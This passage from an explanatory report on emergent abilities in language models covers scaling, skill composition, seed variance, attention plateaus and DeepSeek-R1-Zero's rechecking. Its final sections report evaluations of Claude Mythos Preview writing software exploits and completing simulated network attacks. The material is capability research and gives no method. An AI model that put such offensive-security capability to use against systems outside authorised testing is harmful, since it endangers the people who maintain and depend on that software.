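If every skill takes up the same number of parameters, a network with twice as many parameters holds twice as many skills, so large networks have rare skills that small ones lack. The amount of data also limits which skills a network learns. If a network needs 1,000 relevant examples to learn a skill, it needs about 420,000 training examples in total to learn the sixteenth skill in the table. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) applies this model of skills to limited data and explains that rereading the same text doesn't help with skills missing from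 it.

Michaud and colleagues first tried this on an artificial problem with 500 subtasks. In each, the network had to determine whether the number of ones in a particular set of three bits was odd or even. The subtasks' frequencies followed a power law. Larger networks learned more of the subtasks, each quite suddenly, while the average loss fell smoothly. This shows that the mechanism can work, but the researchers had built the separate skills into the problem.

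The results for language were less clear. In the Pythia family of language models, the loss on a few tokens fell sharply at one model size, but the loss on most tokens fell at several sizes. Michaud and colleagues suggest that most predictions draw on many skills. They acknowledge that a gradual process might explain the same data more simply, and say their riskiest assumption is probably that everything models learn is discrete.

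They also tried to find the skills. They took 10,000 tokens that the smallest Pythia model predicted well, and grouped those that would change the model's parameters in similar ways during training. In one group, the tokens continued numbered sequences. Group sizes fell with an exponent of about −1.24, while the Pythia scaling law implied −1.08. The team put the uncertainty at 0.2 or more, so the agreement is weak support.

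### Tests of the small-skills idea on larger models

In *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested a related idea in more than 110 training runs, using models with up to 6 billion parameters and up to 300 billion tokens of training data. They followed the loss on individual tokens in fixed passages and fitted an S-shaped curve to each. The loss on a typical token stayed high, dropped over a limited period and then levelled off. The same token dropped at about the same time in runs with different random seeds.

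The times of these drops followed a power law, with many early and few late. The researchers used these times and one typical drop shape to closely reconstruct how fast the average loss fell, whether they varied training steps, data or model size. They also gave more weight to texts whose tokens the model was about to learn, which made the loss fall 11% faster.

This is the strongest evidence that a smooth scaling law for real language can consist of many localised improvements. It's weaker evidence for quanta, because a drop in the loss on one token could come from several skills, and each fitted curve allows for only one main drop. Wang and colleagues found the learning times by watching training runs, so the results don't show that anyone could have calculated those times beforehand.

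Two theoretical papers suggest changes to the original model. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) finds that the model predicts well how loss falls with more parameters but usually underestimates how fast loss falls with more training steps. *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (2024) derives the power law of skills from more basic assumptions, but implies that networks learn many skills gradually and in parallel. If so, even single skills might not appear abruptly.

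### Combining skills

Many tasks need several skills at once. In *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models*, Arora and Goyal (2023) studied how a model's competence at combinations of skills depends on its loss. They treated each piece of text as a random combination of skills and measured a reader's understanding of it with multiple-choice questions. Their analysis does not require knowing what the skills are.

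The argument starts from the scaling law for DeepMind's Chinchilla models:

*L* = 1.61 + 406.4/*N*^0.34 + 410.7/*D*^0.28

*N* is the number of parameters and *D* is the number of training tokens. Arora and Goyal interpret the 1.61 as the unpredictability of language, which no model can remove, and the rest of the loss as the model's mistakes. With 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, the loss is 1.86, of which 0.25 comes from mistakes. Using ten times as many parameters and tokens lowers the loss by only 7%, to 1.73, but halves the part that comes from mistakes, to 0.12.

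They then prove that halving the mistakes guarantees the same level of competence at pairs of skills as was previously guaranteed for single skills. To show this, they join two pieces of text and count the result as wrong if either piece contains a mistake. Joining doubles the error rate, which cancels the halving, and the longer text needs twice as many skills. Another tenfold increase in parameters and data extends the same guarantee to groups of four skills.

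With 10,000 skills, there are about 400 trillion groups of four, far more than any training text could demonstrate. A model that is competent at even a tenth of these groups must therefore handle combinations it never saw. A model could thus gain an ability without examples of the whole task from either its developers or its training text. The result assumes that skills combine at random and that mistakes in understanding closely track the loss.

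Arora and Goyal's theory predicts gradual improvement rather than a jump, and they write that "slow emergence" is the more accurate term for most tasks. A test can still show a steep rise if success requires all the skills together, just as exact-match scoring can because it requires every token of an answer to be right.

In *What Do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026), Liu, Sun and colleagues tested whether models learn combined tasks later than simple ones. They followed nine models with 410 million to 13 billion parameters through training on 53 simple tasks and 38 combined ones. One combined task was to turn "run" into "running" and then put it in capitals. Models usually reached a set accuracy on the simple tasks before the combined ones. Copying came first, and multi-step arithmetic was among the last.

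Different models learned the tasks in a similar order, with an average rank correlation of 0.81, even when their training data differed. The researchers could also predict a combined task's progress fairly well from other tasks that the model represented similarly. But the order was consistent only when they counted a task as learned at a fixed accuracy, rather than at a percentage of each model's best score. They checked about every 20 billion tokens whether tasks had crossed the threshold, and did not try to measure how steeply accuracy rose. The results are therefore better evidence that abilities can appear late in training than that they appear suddenly.

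### Tasks that need enough layers

A network may also be too shallow for a task. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (Muşat, 2024) studied the retrieval problem, which extends the induction pattern to a chain of facts. For example, "Alice lives in Switzerland. Bob lives with Alice. Charlie lives with Bob. Where does Charlie live?" has three steps. In one format, large language models could answer questions with up to five steps almost perfectly, without being trained for the task or writing out their reasoning.

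Muşat proved that a transformer needs at least log₃(2*D*) layers to follow a chain of *D* steps. The proof assumes that a position can draw only on positions it already shares information with. Each layer can then at most triple the length of the chain that a position has gathered. For five steps, log₃(10) is about 2.1, so the transformer needs at least three layers.

Muşat then trained 64 small transformers with one to eight layers on five-step chains, rewarding them for finding every intermediate item. Later items in the chain were harder to learn and needed more layers. Muşat trained another 64 only on the final item of a three-step chain, and all failed, however many layers they had. Networks with enough layers were capable of the task, but they could learn it only when the training objective included easier steps.

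In a 24-layer network that Muşat analyzed, an induction head that retrieved the first item in the chain formed abruptly after 450 epochs. Heads in the next layers then formed one after another, each reusing the earlier heads to retrieve a later item. Muşat suggests that ordinary text provides a similar range of easier and harder problems, which could explain how language models learn to reason in steps.

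Muşat also argues that minimum depth disproves the claim that emergent abilities are a mirage, because a network with too few layers can't solve the task however it is scored. The point about layers is true, but Schaeffer and colleagues had accepted that large models can do things that small ones can't. The proof also doesn't show how quickly accuracy rises once a network has enough layers. The minimum is very low, since by the formula 12 layers could be enough for a chain of more than 250,000 steps. Real networks probably need more layers than that, but nobody has shown that a lack of depth held back the smaller models in the plots of 2022.

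### Which accounts predict a jump, and when

| Account | Predicts a jump? | Predicts when? | Largest models tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grokking | Yes, during training | Partly, on small artificial tasks | Language models, with a changed definition |
| Induction heads | Yes, during training | Yes, from batch size and text length | 7 billion parameters for timing; 13 billion for examples of the heads |
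| Many small skills | For a single skill, but not for the average loss | Only if the skill's frequency is known | 6 billion parameters, for single tokens |
| Combined skills | No, though strict tests can show one | Only relative to the simpler skills | 13 billion parameters, for order |
| Minimum depth | Failure below a certain depth, but not a jump above it | Gives a minimum number of layers | Small transformers; language models answered questions only |

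The most precise forecast is for induction heads, but these form in models of every size above one layer. The small-skills model fits the plots of 2022 better, because it explains why a smaller model trained on the same text could lack an ability. Michaud and colleagues suggest that developers could use it to forecast an ability by estimating how often the skill helps with prediction. For three-digit addition, developers would need to count every passage where adding helps, in whatever format. They would also need to know how many parameters the skill takes up, a number that is the same for every skill under the model's assumptions.

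The accounts can also be true together. Muşat's retrieval network formed its first induction head abruptly, then developed more complicated skills that depended on it, in order. Rare skills could likewise appear one by one in a language model while its success on tasks that combine them improves slowly. No one has tested whether this happened in the models that made emergent abilities famous. The studies that followed circuits or skills through training used models with at most 13 billion parameters, while the GPT-3 model that could add three-digit numbers has 175 billion.

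## Chance differences between identical training runs

Two training runs that differ only in their random seed can produce models with different abilities. The plots of 2022 usually showed a single run for each model size, so some of their jumps may have been due to chance.

Suppose that 30% of runs learn a task at one model size and 80% learn it at the next size up. Runs that learn it score 90%, and the others score 5%. A researcher who trains one model of each size could get any of four results:

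| Smaller model | Larger model | Probability | What the plot shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fails | Succeeds | 0.7 × 0.8 = 56% | A leap from 5% to 90% |
| Succeeds | Succeeds | 0.3 × 0.8 = 24% | No change, at 90% |
| Fails | Fails | 0.7 × 0.2 = 14% | No change, at 5% |
| Succeeds | Fails | 0.3 × 0.2 = 6% | A collapse from 90% to 5% |

With hundreds of runs at each size, the researcher would see the average score rise from about 31% to 73%. The most common score would still jump from 5% to 90%, and no run would score near either average.

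### Addition with hundreds of seeds

Zhao and colleagues found this pattern in small transformers trained to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested on 40-digit numbers. They varied the models' size by changing either the number of layers or their width, and at each size they trained 200 copies that differed only in their random seed. The models wrote their answers backwards and received hints about digit positions, which earlier research had found to help with longer numbers.

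At many sizes the scores fell into two clusters, one low and one high. As the models grew, the most common score jumped at one size, while the average rose more evenly. The share of runs that scored above 20% also rose gradually, except that successful runs appeared abruptly when the models went from two layers to three.

Zhao and colleagues interpret that exception as showing the minimum capacity needed for the task. Most runs did not succeed until the models were larger. A researcher who trained one model of each size would probably notice only the later jump, and might conclude that smaller models could not learn the task.

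When the team followed individual seed numbers across model sizes, the same experiment gave a smooth curve for some seeds and a sudden leap for others. A seed number produces unrelated starting weights at different sizes, so each curve is effectively a series of random draws.

In a second task, 250 copies at each size were trained to count upwards. As the networks became wider, average accuracy fell before it rose. The successful runs kept improving as width increased, and only the share of runs that succeeded dipped. Wei had cited such declines as evidence against the scoring argument. A changing chance of success could produce them.

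Exact-match scoring could also have created the two clusters, so the researchers scored the addition models again with a continuous measure. They took the highest loss on any single token in each answer, then averaged these losses over all the answers. They used the highest loss because one bad digit among 40 would barely change an average over the answer's tokens. The two clusters still appeared. This measure is also harsh, since it depends on the worst-predicted digit, but it has no cutoff that could split similar runs into two groups.

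### Language models with a reset layer

Training hundreds of large language models from scratch would cost too much, so Zhao and colleagues partly reset existing ones. They took models from the open Qwen2.5 family and replaced the weights of the last attention layer and the output layer with random numbers. They then trained each whole model further on mixtures of news text and practice questions for MMLU, the multiple-choice test. They made 80 copies for each mixture, each with a different random reset. The table shows the results for the model with 0.5 billion parameters.

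| Share of MMLU questions in the mixture | Accuracy on MMLU |
|---|---|
| 5% | Near 0% for most copies |
| 10% | Two clusters, one near 0% and one at 25% or more |
| Above 20% | Around 25% or more for all copies |

Guessing scores 25%, so a copy that scored near 0% was failing to give valid answers. The clusters therefore mainly separate copies that had relearned the answer format from those that hadn't. Some copies in the upper cluster had also recovered part of the original model's knowledge.

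When MMLU questions made up 10% of the mixture, all copies of the 1.5-billion-parameter model scored around 25% or more, with no failing cluster. With fewer questions, the copies split into two groups. The two model sizes are not quite comparable, because the larger model went through its training data five times and the smaller one only twice.

The loss on MMLU answers was clustered too. For the smaller model at 10%, the probability of such a split arising from a single-peaked distribution was below one in a thousand in a statistical test. But the ordinary training loss of the 80 copies formed one smooth peak, so a developer watching only that loss could not have told which copies would fail.

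The practice questions trained the models for this ability. Zhao and colleagues also trained small transformers to turn statements into questions, using examples that fitted two grammatical rules. One rule moves the main auxiliary verb to the front, as English does, and the other moves whichever auxiliary comes first. The rules differ on "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move", which the second rule turns into "Doesn't my unicorn who sing does move?"

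Most six-layer networks followed the English rule on every test sentence, but some never did, so the seed influenced which rule they learned. Three-layer networks clustered at around 70%, applying neither rule consistently.

### The moment an ability arrives

Chance also affects when an ability appears during training. In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) released extra training runs of the Pythia language models, bringing the total to ten for each of five sizes between 14 and 410 million parameters. The ten runs at each size started with different weights and were trained on the same text in different orders.

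In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) used saved copies of the models from these runs to find when four abilities appeared. In one test, the prompt gave a string of numbers and then repeated it without the last number, which the model had to supply. The other tests involved completing a repeated word, continuing a numbered list, and working out which of two people in a sentence had received something. An ability counted as present once the model gave the correct token the highest probability.

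Models of the same size gained the same ability at different times in different training runs. Some of the smaller models never learned to copy a string, but all ten runs learned to do so at both 160 million and 410 million parameters. Larger models gained abilities earlier on average.

The probability of the correct token stayed very low and then rose sharply between one saved copy and the next. Because this probability is a continuous measure, exact-match scoring cannot explain the rise. But most of the copies are 1,000 training steps apart, or about 2 billion tokens, so the rise could have been more gradual than it appears. Each result also comes from a single prompt. Baherwani and colleagues found that the timing of the rise varied between prompts for the same task, so an average over many prompts would probably rise less steeply.

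### Moving attention patterns back in time

To find out what had been missing before an ability arrived, the team transplanted attention patterns from a later copy of a model into an earlier one. An attention head gives each earlier token a weight and mixes information from the tokens in those proportions. The experiment had four steps:

1. Take the last saved copy without the ability and the first one with it.
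2. Run the later copy on the prompt and record the attention weights of one head.
3. Run the earlier copy on the same prompt, replacing that head's attention weights with the recorded ones and leaving all the model's parameters alone.
4. Measure how much more probable the correct token becomes. Repeat this for every head, then transplant the patterns of the 16 most effective heads together.

The transplanted patterns recovered most of the gap between the two copies. The earlier model could therefore already do much of the rest of the computation, but it attended to the wrong tokens. No single head was enough, because copying a string needed one head that attended to the previous token and another that found the token to copy, much as induction heads do.

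This is strong evidence that attention was the bottleneck for these tasks, but they mostly require finding the right token, such as a number to copy, with little calculation afterward. In a sum, the network still has to add the digits after finding them, and Baherwani and colleagues did not test arithmetic.

### Why a plateau ends suddenly

Nobody knows the ideal attention pattern for ordinary text in advance, so Baherwani and colleagues built a task where it is known. The network receives 16 random bits and has to produce 16 more. Each output bit depends on three of the input bits and is 1 if an odd number of them are 1. To predict an output bit, the network must learn which of the 560 possible sets of three input bits determines it.

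The loss stayed level for long periods, then dropped suddenly. In one drop that the researchers examined closely, two attention heads had together found the inputs for one output bit. When the researchers added a bonus to the attention scores of the correct inputs, the plateaus disappeared and the network learned almost at once. In a harder version with eight relevant inputs per output, a network made almost no progress in 10,000 steps without the bonus and finished in under 1,000 with it.

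The method comes from *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?* (2025), in which Gopalani and Hu trained small transformers to add neighbouring numbers in a list. They also copied parts of a fully trained network into new ones. Copying the attention weights and word vectors removed the plateau in the loss, but copying other layers did not. In ordinary training, the share of attention on the correct positions was already growing while the loss barely moved.

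*The emergence of sparse attention* (Zucchet, D'Angelo and colleagues, 2025) explains mathematically why such slow progress ends in a sudden drop in loss. Suppose only one of 512 tokens contains the information needed, and attention starts out evenly spread. That token has a weight of only 1/512, so the network learns very slowly how to use it. Until the network has begun to learn this, training does little to increase the token's weight. Small gains in the weight and in the network's ability to use the token then speed each other up, and the loss falls quickly.

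In simulations of a simplified model, the length of the plateau closely followed this formula:

plateau length ≈ 1.51 × *T*^0.99 × *d*^0.49 / *B*^0.99

*T* is the number of tokens in the input, *d* is how many numbers represent each token, and *B* is how often the relevant token appears. Doubling the length of the input roughly doubles the plateau, and showing the relevant token twice roughly halves it. Standard transformers showed the same tendencies with different exponents. Real text may behave differently, since Aoyama and colleagues found that induction heads formed after fewer updates when texts were longer. Longer texts may contain more repetition, which would shorten the plateau.

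Changes inside a network can show that it is about to gain an ability. In *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, Howe (2026) trained 30 identical two-layer transformers on an artificial language, and they learned to continue repeated patterns after 5,650 to 7,400 steps. An attention head that attends to the previous token formed about 975 steps earlier, and the runs developed this head in almost exactly the same order as they gained the ability. Whether the head predicts the ability depends on the training data, however. In a language where attending to the previous token was useful in itself, the head also formed in all ten runs that Howe had designed so that the ability could never appear.

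### Why larger models succeed more often

A larger network has more chances to find the right pattern. *Pareto Frontiers in Neural Feature Learning* (Edelman, Goel and colleagues, 2023) studied this with a puzzle in which a few of many switches control a light bulb, and flipping any of those few turns it on or off. A network has to work out which switches matter from a limited set of examples. The researchers trained 50 networks for each combination of width and number of examples. Wider networks succeeded more often and needed fewer examples.

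Their explanation is that some neurons happen to start with weights that make the pattern easier to find. If each neuron has a probability *q* of being lucky in this way, a network with *r* neurons has at least one lucky neuron with probability

1 − (1 − *q*)^*r*

If each neuron has a 1% chance of being lucky (*q* = 1%), the chance that a network has at least one lucky neuron is 10% with 10 neurons, 63% with 100 and 95% with 300. This chance rises smoothly with size, even though any one network either has a lucky neuron or doesn't. This is a simplification, because Edelman and colleagues show that more data or more training steps can also make up for bad luck.

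Attention heads may work in a similar way. Baherwani and colleagues found that adding heads improved learning on both of their artificial tasks, and suggest that each head searches for the pattern independently. On the 16-bit task, a network of fixed width could learn even when they divided it into 128 tiny heads. On the other task, which required inferring a rule from earlier text, the network learned more slowly with heads that small.

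### Consequences for the dispute over jumps

These results weaken a broad version of the scoring argument, which says that a continuous measure always turns a jump into a smooth curve. Zhao and colleagues still found two clusters when they measured loss, and Baherwani and colleagues still found sharp rises in probability. The chance of success is mostly what changes smoothly with size in Zhao and colleagues' experiments, and nobody can measure it from one run. A forecaster would need to predict both that chance and how well a successful run performs.

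The results are also a problem for anyone who uses a plot to infer the size at which models gain an ability. A model may succeed or fail because of chance in its training run. In a summary for the machine-learning conference ICML, Zhao and colleagues warn against using a single model to judge what models of its size can do.

Chance alone can't explain the 2022 plots. If model size didn't affect the chance of success, scores would have dropped sharply about as often as they jumped, but they mostly rose. Chance also matters less for tests that combine many unrelated skills. Suppose a test gives equal weight to 100 skills, and each run has an independent 30% chance of learning each one. Nearly every run would score between 20% and 40%, without separate clusters. Two clusters appear when much of the score depends on a single ability, as MMLU scores depend on giving a valid answer.

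### How far anyone has repeated large runs

On many common tests, the seed makes little difference to the overall score. Van der Wal and colleagues found only two outliers among their 50 runs. Both were runs of 410-million-parameter models and had sudden spikes in the loss. But models with similar scores often got different questions right. Agreement between pairs of finished models was only about 0.5, on a scale where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means identical answers.

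*Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) compared the word predictions of five runs at each model size from the same collection. The predictions became more alike while the runs were learning how common each word is, then grew apart as the runs began to use context, although the loss fell steadily throughout. The larger models slowly became more alike again, while the smallest ended about as different as they had begun.

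In *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks*, Madaan, Singh and colleagues (2024) trained ten much larger models, each with 7 billion parameters, that differed only in their starting weights. Scores on most tests typically varied by about one percentage point or less. But the runs stopped after 210 billion tokens, when MMLU scores were still close to chance. The team also trained a single 13-billion-parameter model for longer, and its MMLU performance jumped at around 800 billion tokens, on both accuracy and a continuous measure. The ten runs therefore ended too early to show whether 7-billion-parameter models would split into two clusters on MMLU.

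*Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) used three seeds at 3 billion parameters to check the effect of a preliminary stage of training. In each test category, the effect had the same direction across all three seeds, but three runs are too few to show whether results fall into clusters.

Nobody has trained many copies of a frontier model, so we don't know how large these chance differences are in the most capable systems. The Pythia runs that Baherwani and colleagues studied had at most 410 million parameters, and the Qwen models were copies of finished models with two layers reset. The research group Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $500 million in 2024 on the final training runs of the models it released. Doing each of those runs ten times would have cost about $5 billion, as much as the company spent on all its research and development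 compute that year.

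## Abilities that developers of recent models say they did not train

In three well-known cases from 2025 and 2026, developers said they had not trained a model for an ability it showed. One language model began to recheck its work, a video generator solved mazes, and another language model wrote working attacks on browser software. Outsiders have been able to examine the rechecking most closely because the developer released that model.

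### A reward for the answer alone

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek presented DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which it had trained from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a text-predicting model with 671 billion parameters (Guo, Yang and colleagues, *DeepSeek-R1*, 2025). The team skipped the usual training on example answers and went straight to reinforcement learning, because they suspected that human examples would limit the ways of reasoning the model could find.

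The questions came from fields such as mathematics and programming, where a program can check the answer. The model wrote 16 answers to each question. An answer earned one reward for being correct and another for marking off its reasoning from its final answer in the required format. The training program then compared the 16 rewards:

*A*ᵢ = (*r*ᵢ − mean of *r*) / (standard deviation of *r*)

Here *r*ᵢ is the reward for answer *i*, and *A*ᵢ is its advantage, which sets how strongly training makes that answer more or less likely. Suppose all 16 answers have the right format and four are correct. If a correct answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each correct answer then has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58, regardless of the reasoning that led to it.

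During this training, the model's average score on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for American high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its solutions grew longer, and it increasingly checked its steps and tried other approaches. While solving one algebra problem, it wrote, "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here."

To measure the change, the team counted uses of ten words that suggest reflection, such as "wait", "mistake" and "check". The count rose five- to sevenfold during training. "Wait" was nearly absent at first, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and spiked after step 8,000.

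The spike may come from longer answers rather than a new way of reasoning. At step 8,200, the team doubled the maximum answer length to 65,536 tokens, and they attribute a jump in both length and accuracy to this change. Longer answers have room for more words of every kind, including "wait". The team also prompted the model to think through its reasoning before answering, but did not ask it to recheck that reasoning.

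### Rechecking before reinforcement learning

Outsiders could run both DeepSeek-R1-Zero and the model it started from, DeepSeek-V3-Base. In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave the base model 500 mathematics problems. Without reinforcement learning, it wrote a fair number of passages such as "Wait, I'm overthinking. Let's try again." DeepSeek-R1-Zero wrote such passages more often, but its answers were not necessarily more accurate when it did. The accuracy comparison is hard to interpret because a model may recheck its work more on harder problems.

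Liu and colleagues also found a reason for longer answers that is unrelated to better reasoning. The usual form of the training algorithm divides each answer's advantage by its length. A wrong answer with an advantage of −0.58 receives a penalty of 0.0058 per token if it is 100 tokens long, but only 0.00058 if it is 1,000 tokens long. Training therefore discourages long wrong answers less than short ones. When the researchers removed this bias and a related one, their models stopped producing longer and longer wrong answers. The bias could explain some of the extra length of the DeepSeek model's answers, but not its higher accuracy.

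*Rethinking Reflection in Pre-Training* (2025) found the ability at an even earlier stage. The researchers gave models a chain of reasoning that led to a wrong answer, added the word "Wait," and let them continue. Models could recover from the error at various points during pre-training. Because the researchers supplied "Wait," the result shows that models can correct a mistake when prompted, but not that they tend to look for mistakes on their own. Reinforcement learning may have changed how often models look for mistakes more than it changed their ability to correct them.

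DeepSeek's description of its data fits this reading. Guo and colleagues write that they pre-trained the base model only on ordinary web pages and e-books, without deliberately adding text generated by other models. But some of the pages contained many answers from OpenAI's models, and the mathematical and programming text included much worked reasoning. They say this exposure enabled the base model to produce plausible solutions, and reinforcement learning could then select and strengthen the good ones.

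### Where "wait" comes from

In *Inherited, Not Invented* (October 2026), Kou, Hou and colleagues traced the word "wait" through the training of many open models. Eighteen of the runs they examined applied reinforcement learning directly to models that hardly ever used the word. Accuracy on 500 mathematics problems rose by a median of 42.9 percentage points, but "wait" remained almost absent in 17 of the 18 runs. The table gives examples of different kinds of training.

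| Model and training stage | Accuracy before and after | "Wait" per 1,000 tokens, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B: reinforcement learning | 10.8% → 91.4% | 0 → below 0.01 |
| General-Reasoner-Qwen3-4B: reinforcement learning | 71.2% → 79.0% | Below 0.01 → 0.29 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B: imitation of written reasoning | 35.8% → 89.5% | Below 0.01 → 3.25 |
| OLMo-3 7B: later stage of pre-training | 0.1% → 35.7% | 0.04 → 4.03 |
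| OLMo-3 7B: reinforcement learning after pre-training | 52.3% → 84.9% | 5.07 → 12.68 |

The gain in mathematical ability was smaller than the first row shows, because the prompt format suited the original model poorly. The second row is the one exception among the 18 runs. The OLMo-3 rows are especially informative because the model's developers released saved copies from every stage of training. The word "Wait" became common when the training data began to include written-out reasoning, and reinforcement learning then multiplied its frequency.

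Reinforcement learning that rewards correct answers can also remove the word "wait". The researchers trained a small model on 512 solutions with sentences that began with "Wait", after which it used the word 7.5 times per 1,000 tokens. After 400 steps of reinforcement learning, the word did not appear once in 3 million tokens, while accuracy rose from 41.0% to 77.6%.

OLMo-3 kept using the word "wait" after reinforcement learning, but used it differently. Kou and colleagues inserted arithmetic errors into half-finished solutions and let the model continue. Before reinforcement learning, it wrote "wait" soon after 47.1% of the errors, and afterwards after 73.7%. The rate when there was no error rose less, from 19.9% to 25.4%. Reinforcement learning therefore made the word a better signal of a mistake in this model, although it had not introduced the word.

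The study tracked the word "wait", but a model can recheck its work without writing it. The study's reinforcement-learning runs also used models of at most 32 billion parameters, far smaller than DeepSeek's. Still, the study and the tests on DeepSeek-V3-Base together make it unlikely that DeepSeek-R1-Zero learned rechecking from scratch. Rechecking was nonetheless untargeted, because no reward depended on it. The training targeted solving mathematics problems, and rechecking was one way to get more of them right.

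### Mazes and image editing in a video generator

Wiedemer and colleagues at Google DeepMind made a similar claim about video models in *Video models are zero-shot learners and reasoners* (2025). They tested Veo 3, which Google had trained to generate short videos. They gave it an opening image and a written instruction, and treated the resulting video as its answer. They had it edit a picture by asking for a video in which the change takes place, and solve a maze by asking for one in which an object moves along the open path to the goal.

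Veo 3 performed a wide range of visual tasks that, according to the researchers, it had not been explicitly trained for. It solved 78% of mazes on a five-by-five grid at least once in ten attempts, compared with 14% for its predecessor, Veo 2. The success rate for a user who asks only once will be lower.

Outsiders can give the system the same prompts, but they can't search its training videos, which may well have included animated mazes and photo-editing tutorials, much as GPT-2's training web pages included translations. The system also uses a language model to rewrite prompts, so some solutions might have come from that model. To check this, the researchers gave several tasks, including mazes, to a Gemini language model alone, and it could not solve them reliably. This makes it more likely that the video generator produced the solutions, but it doesn't show what the generator had learned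 from.

### Claude Mythos Preview and software security

Of these abilities, skill at attacking software has had the largest practical consequences. In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose language model that it decided not to release to the public, largely because of this skill. It gave access to companies and other organisations that maintain important software, so that they could find and repair weaknesses first.

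Claude Mythos Preview can find flaws in software and write exploits, which are programs that use a flaw to do something the software should prevent. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, "We did not explicitly train Mythos Preview to have these capabilities." They attributed the abilities to general improvements in writing code, reasoning and working independently.

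Their best-known figures come from a test on Firefox. The previous model, Claude Opus 4.6, turned known flaws in the browser's JavaScript engine into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview did so 181 times and gained partial control another 29 times. The test left out some of the real browser's defences.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), a document on the model's abilities and risks, reports 250 attempts in the formal version of this test, which would make the success rate about 72%. Almost all of the 181 exploits used the same two flaws. When the testers removed those flaws, Mythos Preview still outperformed the earlier models. In all, it used four flaws, while Opus 4.6 could use only one, and not reliably.

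All-or-nothing scoring could explain part of the steep rise, since an exploit fails if any necessary step fails. Carlini and colleagues also reported a test with five levels of severity, from a simple crash to full control of a program. They ran each model once from each of about 7,000 starting points in open-source software. Opus 4.6 caused roughly 250 to 275 crashes at the two lowest levels and one at the third, and never gained full control. Mythos Preview caused 595 crashes at the two lowest levels, roughly twice as many, and a handful at the third and fourth. It gained full control ten times.

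### What outside testers found

The UK government's AI Security Institute ran its own tests, described in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. The model completed 73% of expert-level challenges, which require it to break into a computer system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. No model could complete any challenge at that level before April 2025.

AISI also tested models on a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network, which it estimates would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview completed all 32 steps in three of ten attempts, and no earlier model had done so. It did not complete a second simulation, which involved industrial equipment. The simulated networks had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so the results don't show whether the model could attack a well-defended company.

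Academic researchers developed two harder tests of exploit writing, ExploitBench and ExploitGym. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues at Anthropic, 2026) reports Mythos Preview's results on both. Anthropic ran the Claude models itself, and ExploitBench's creators checked the results and transcripts for their test.

| Test | Who ran the models | Claude Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview |
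|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench: full control, out of 41 flaws | Anthropic, with outside checks | 0 | 21 |
| ExploitGym: successful exploits, out of 898 flaws | Anthropic | 15 | 157 |
| Network simulation: complete attacks in ten attempts | AISI | 0 | 3 |
| Network simulation: average steps completed, out of 32 | AISI | 16 | 22 |

In the network simulation, the gain looks smaller by steps than by complete attacks: on average, Mythos Preview got 38% further than Opus 4.6.

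### Whether the jump was as large as claimed

In June 2026, Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* reviewed the public evidence and combined about fifteen security tests, most of which measure exploit writing, into one index. On this index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Some sceptics had judged the two models equally good, partly because they looked at results from an early version of Mythos Preview or at tests on which both models scored near the maximum.

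Epoch AI was less sure that Mythos Preview was much better at finding flaws. The number of serious flaws reported across 21 large organisations was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in free use of the model, and an older model might have found many of the same flaws with as much spent on the search. In curl, heavily checked software for transferring data, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that the model was better than the AI tools the project had used before.

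AISI tracks progress by the length of the security tasks that models can complete. In November 2025 it estimated that this length doubled every eight months, and in February 2026 it revised the figure to 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 substantially exceeded the faster trend, though AISI could not tell whether a new trend had begun.

A newer version of the model did better. By May it had completed the 32-step attack in six of ten attempts and the industrial simulation in three of ten, Shah (2026) reports in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*.

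The outside tests are therefore evidence of a large gain in writing exploits, though perhaps not in finding flaws. They can't show what produced the gain, because a model trained on thousands of security exercises could have had the same scores.

### What "not explicitly trained" leaves open

Anthropic's statement is evidence of what its staff aimed for, because they know which training tasks they built. The training data may still have included material about security. Anthropic describes the data only as a mixture of public web material, public and private datasets, and text generated by other models. The web contains a great deal of writing about software flaws, some with complete worked examples.

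When Carlini and colleagues asked Mythos Preview to exploit known flaws in the Linux operating system, it referred in a few cases to published walkthroughs, which is direct evidence that it had learned from such writing. They therefore put more weight on flaws that nobody had reported, including one that had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The model can't have copied the discovery of an unknown flaw from its training text, but it could have learned the general methods from that text, since Carlini and colleagues describe the techniques it used as well understood.

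Training on code makes the ability less surprising too. A programmer repairing a flaw has to find it and understand what it allows an attacker to do, and writing an exploit takes much of the same work. Carlini and colleagues say that the same improvements made the model better at both repairing flaws and exploiting them. The untargeted ability is much closer to the targeted one here than tracking a review's sentiment is to predicting its next character.

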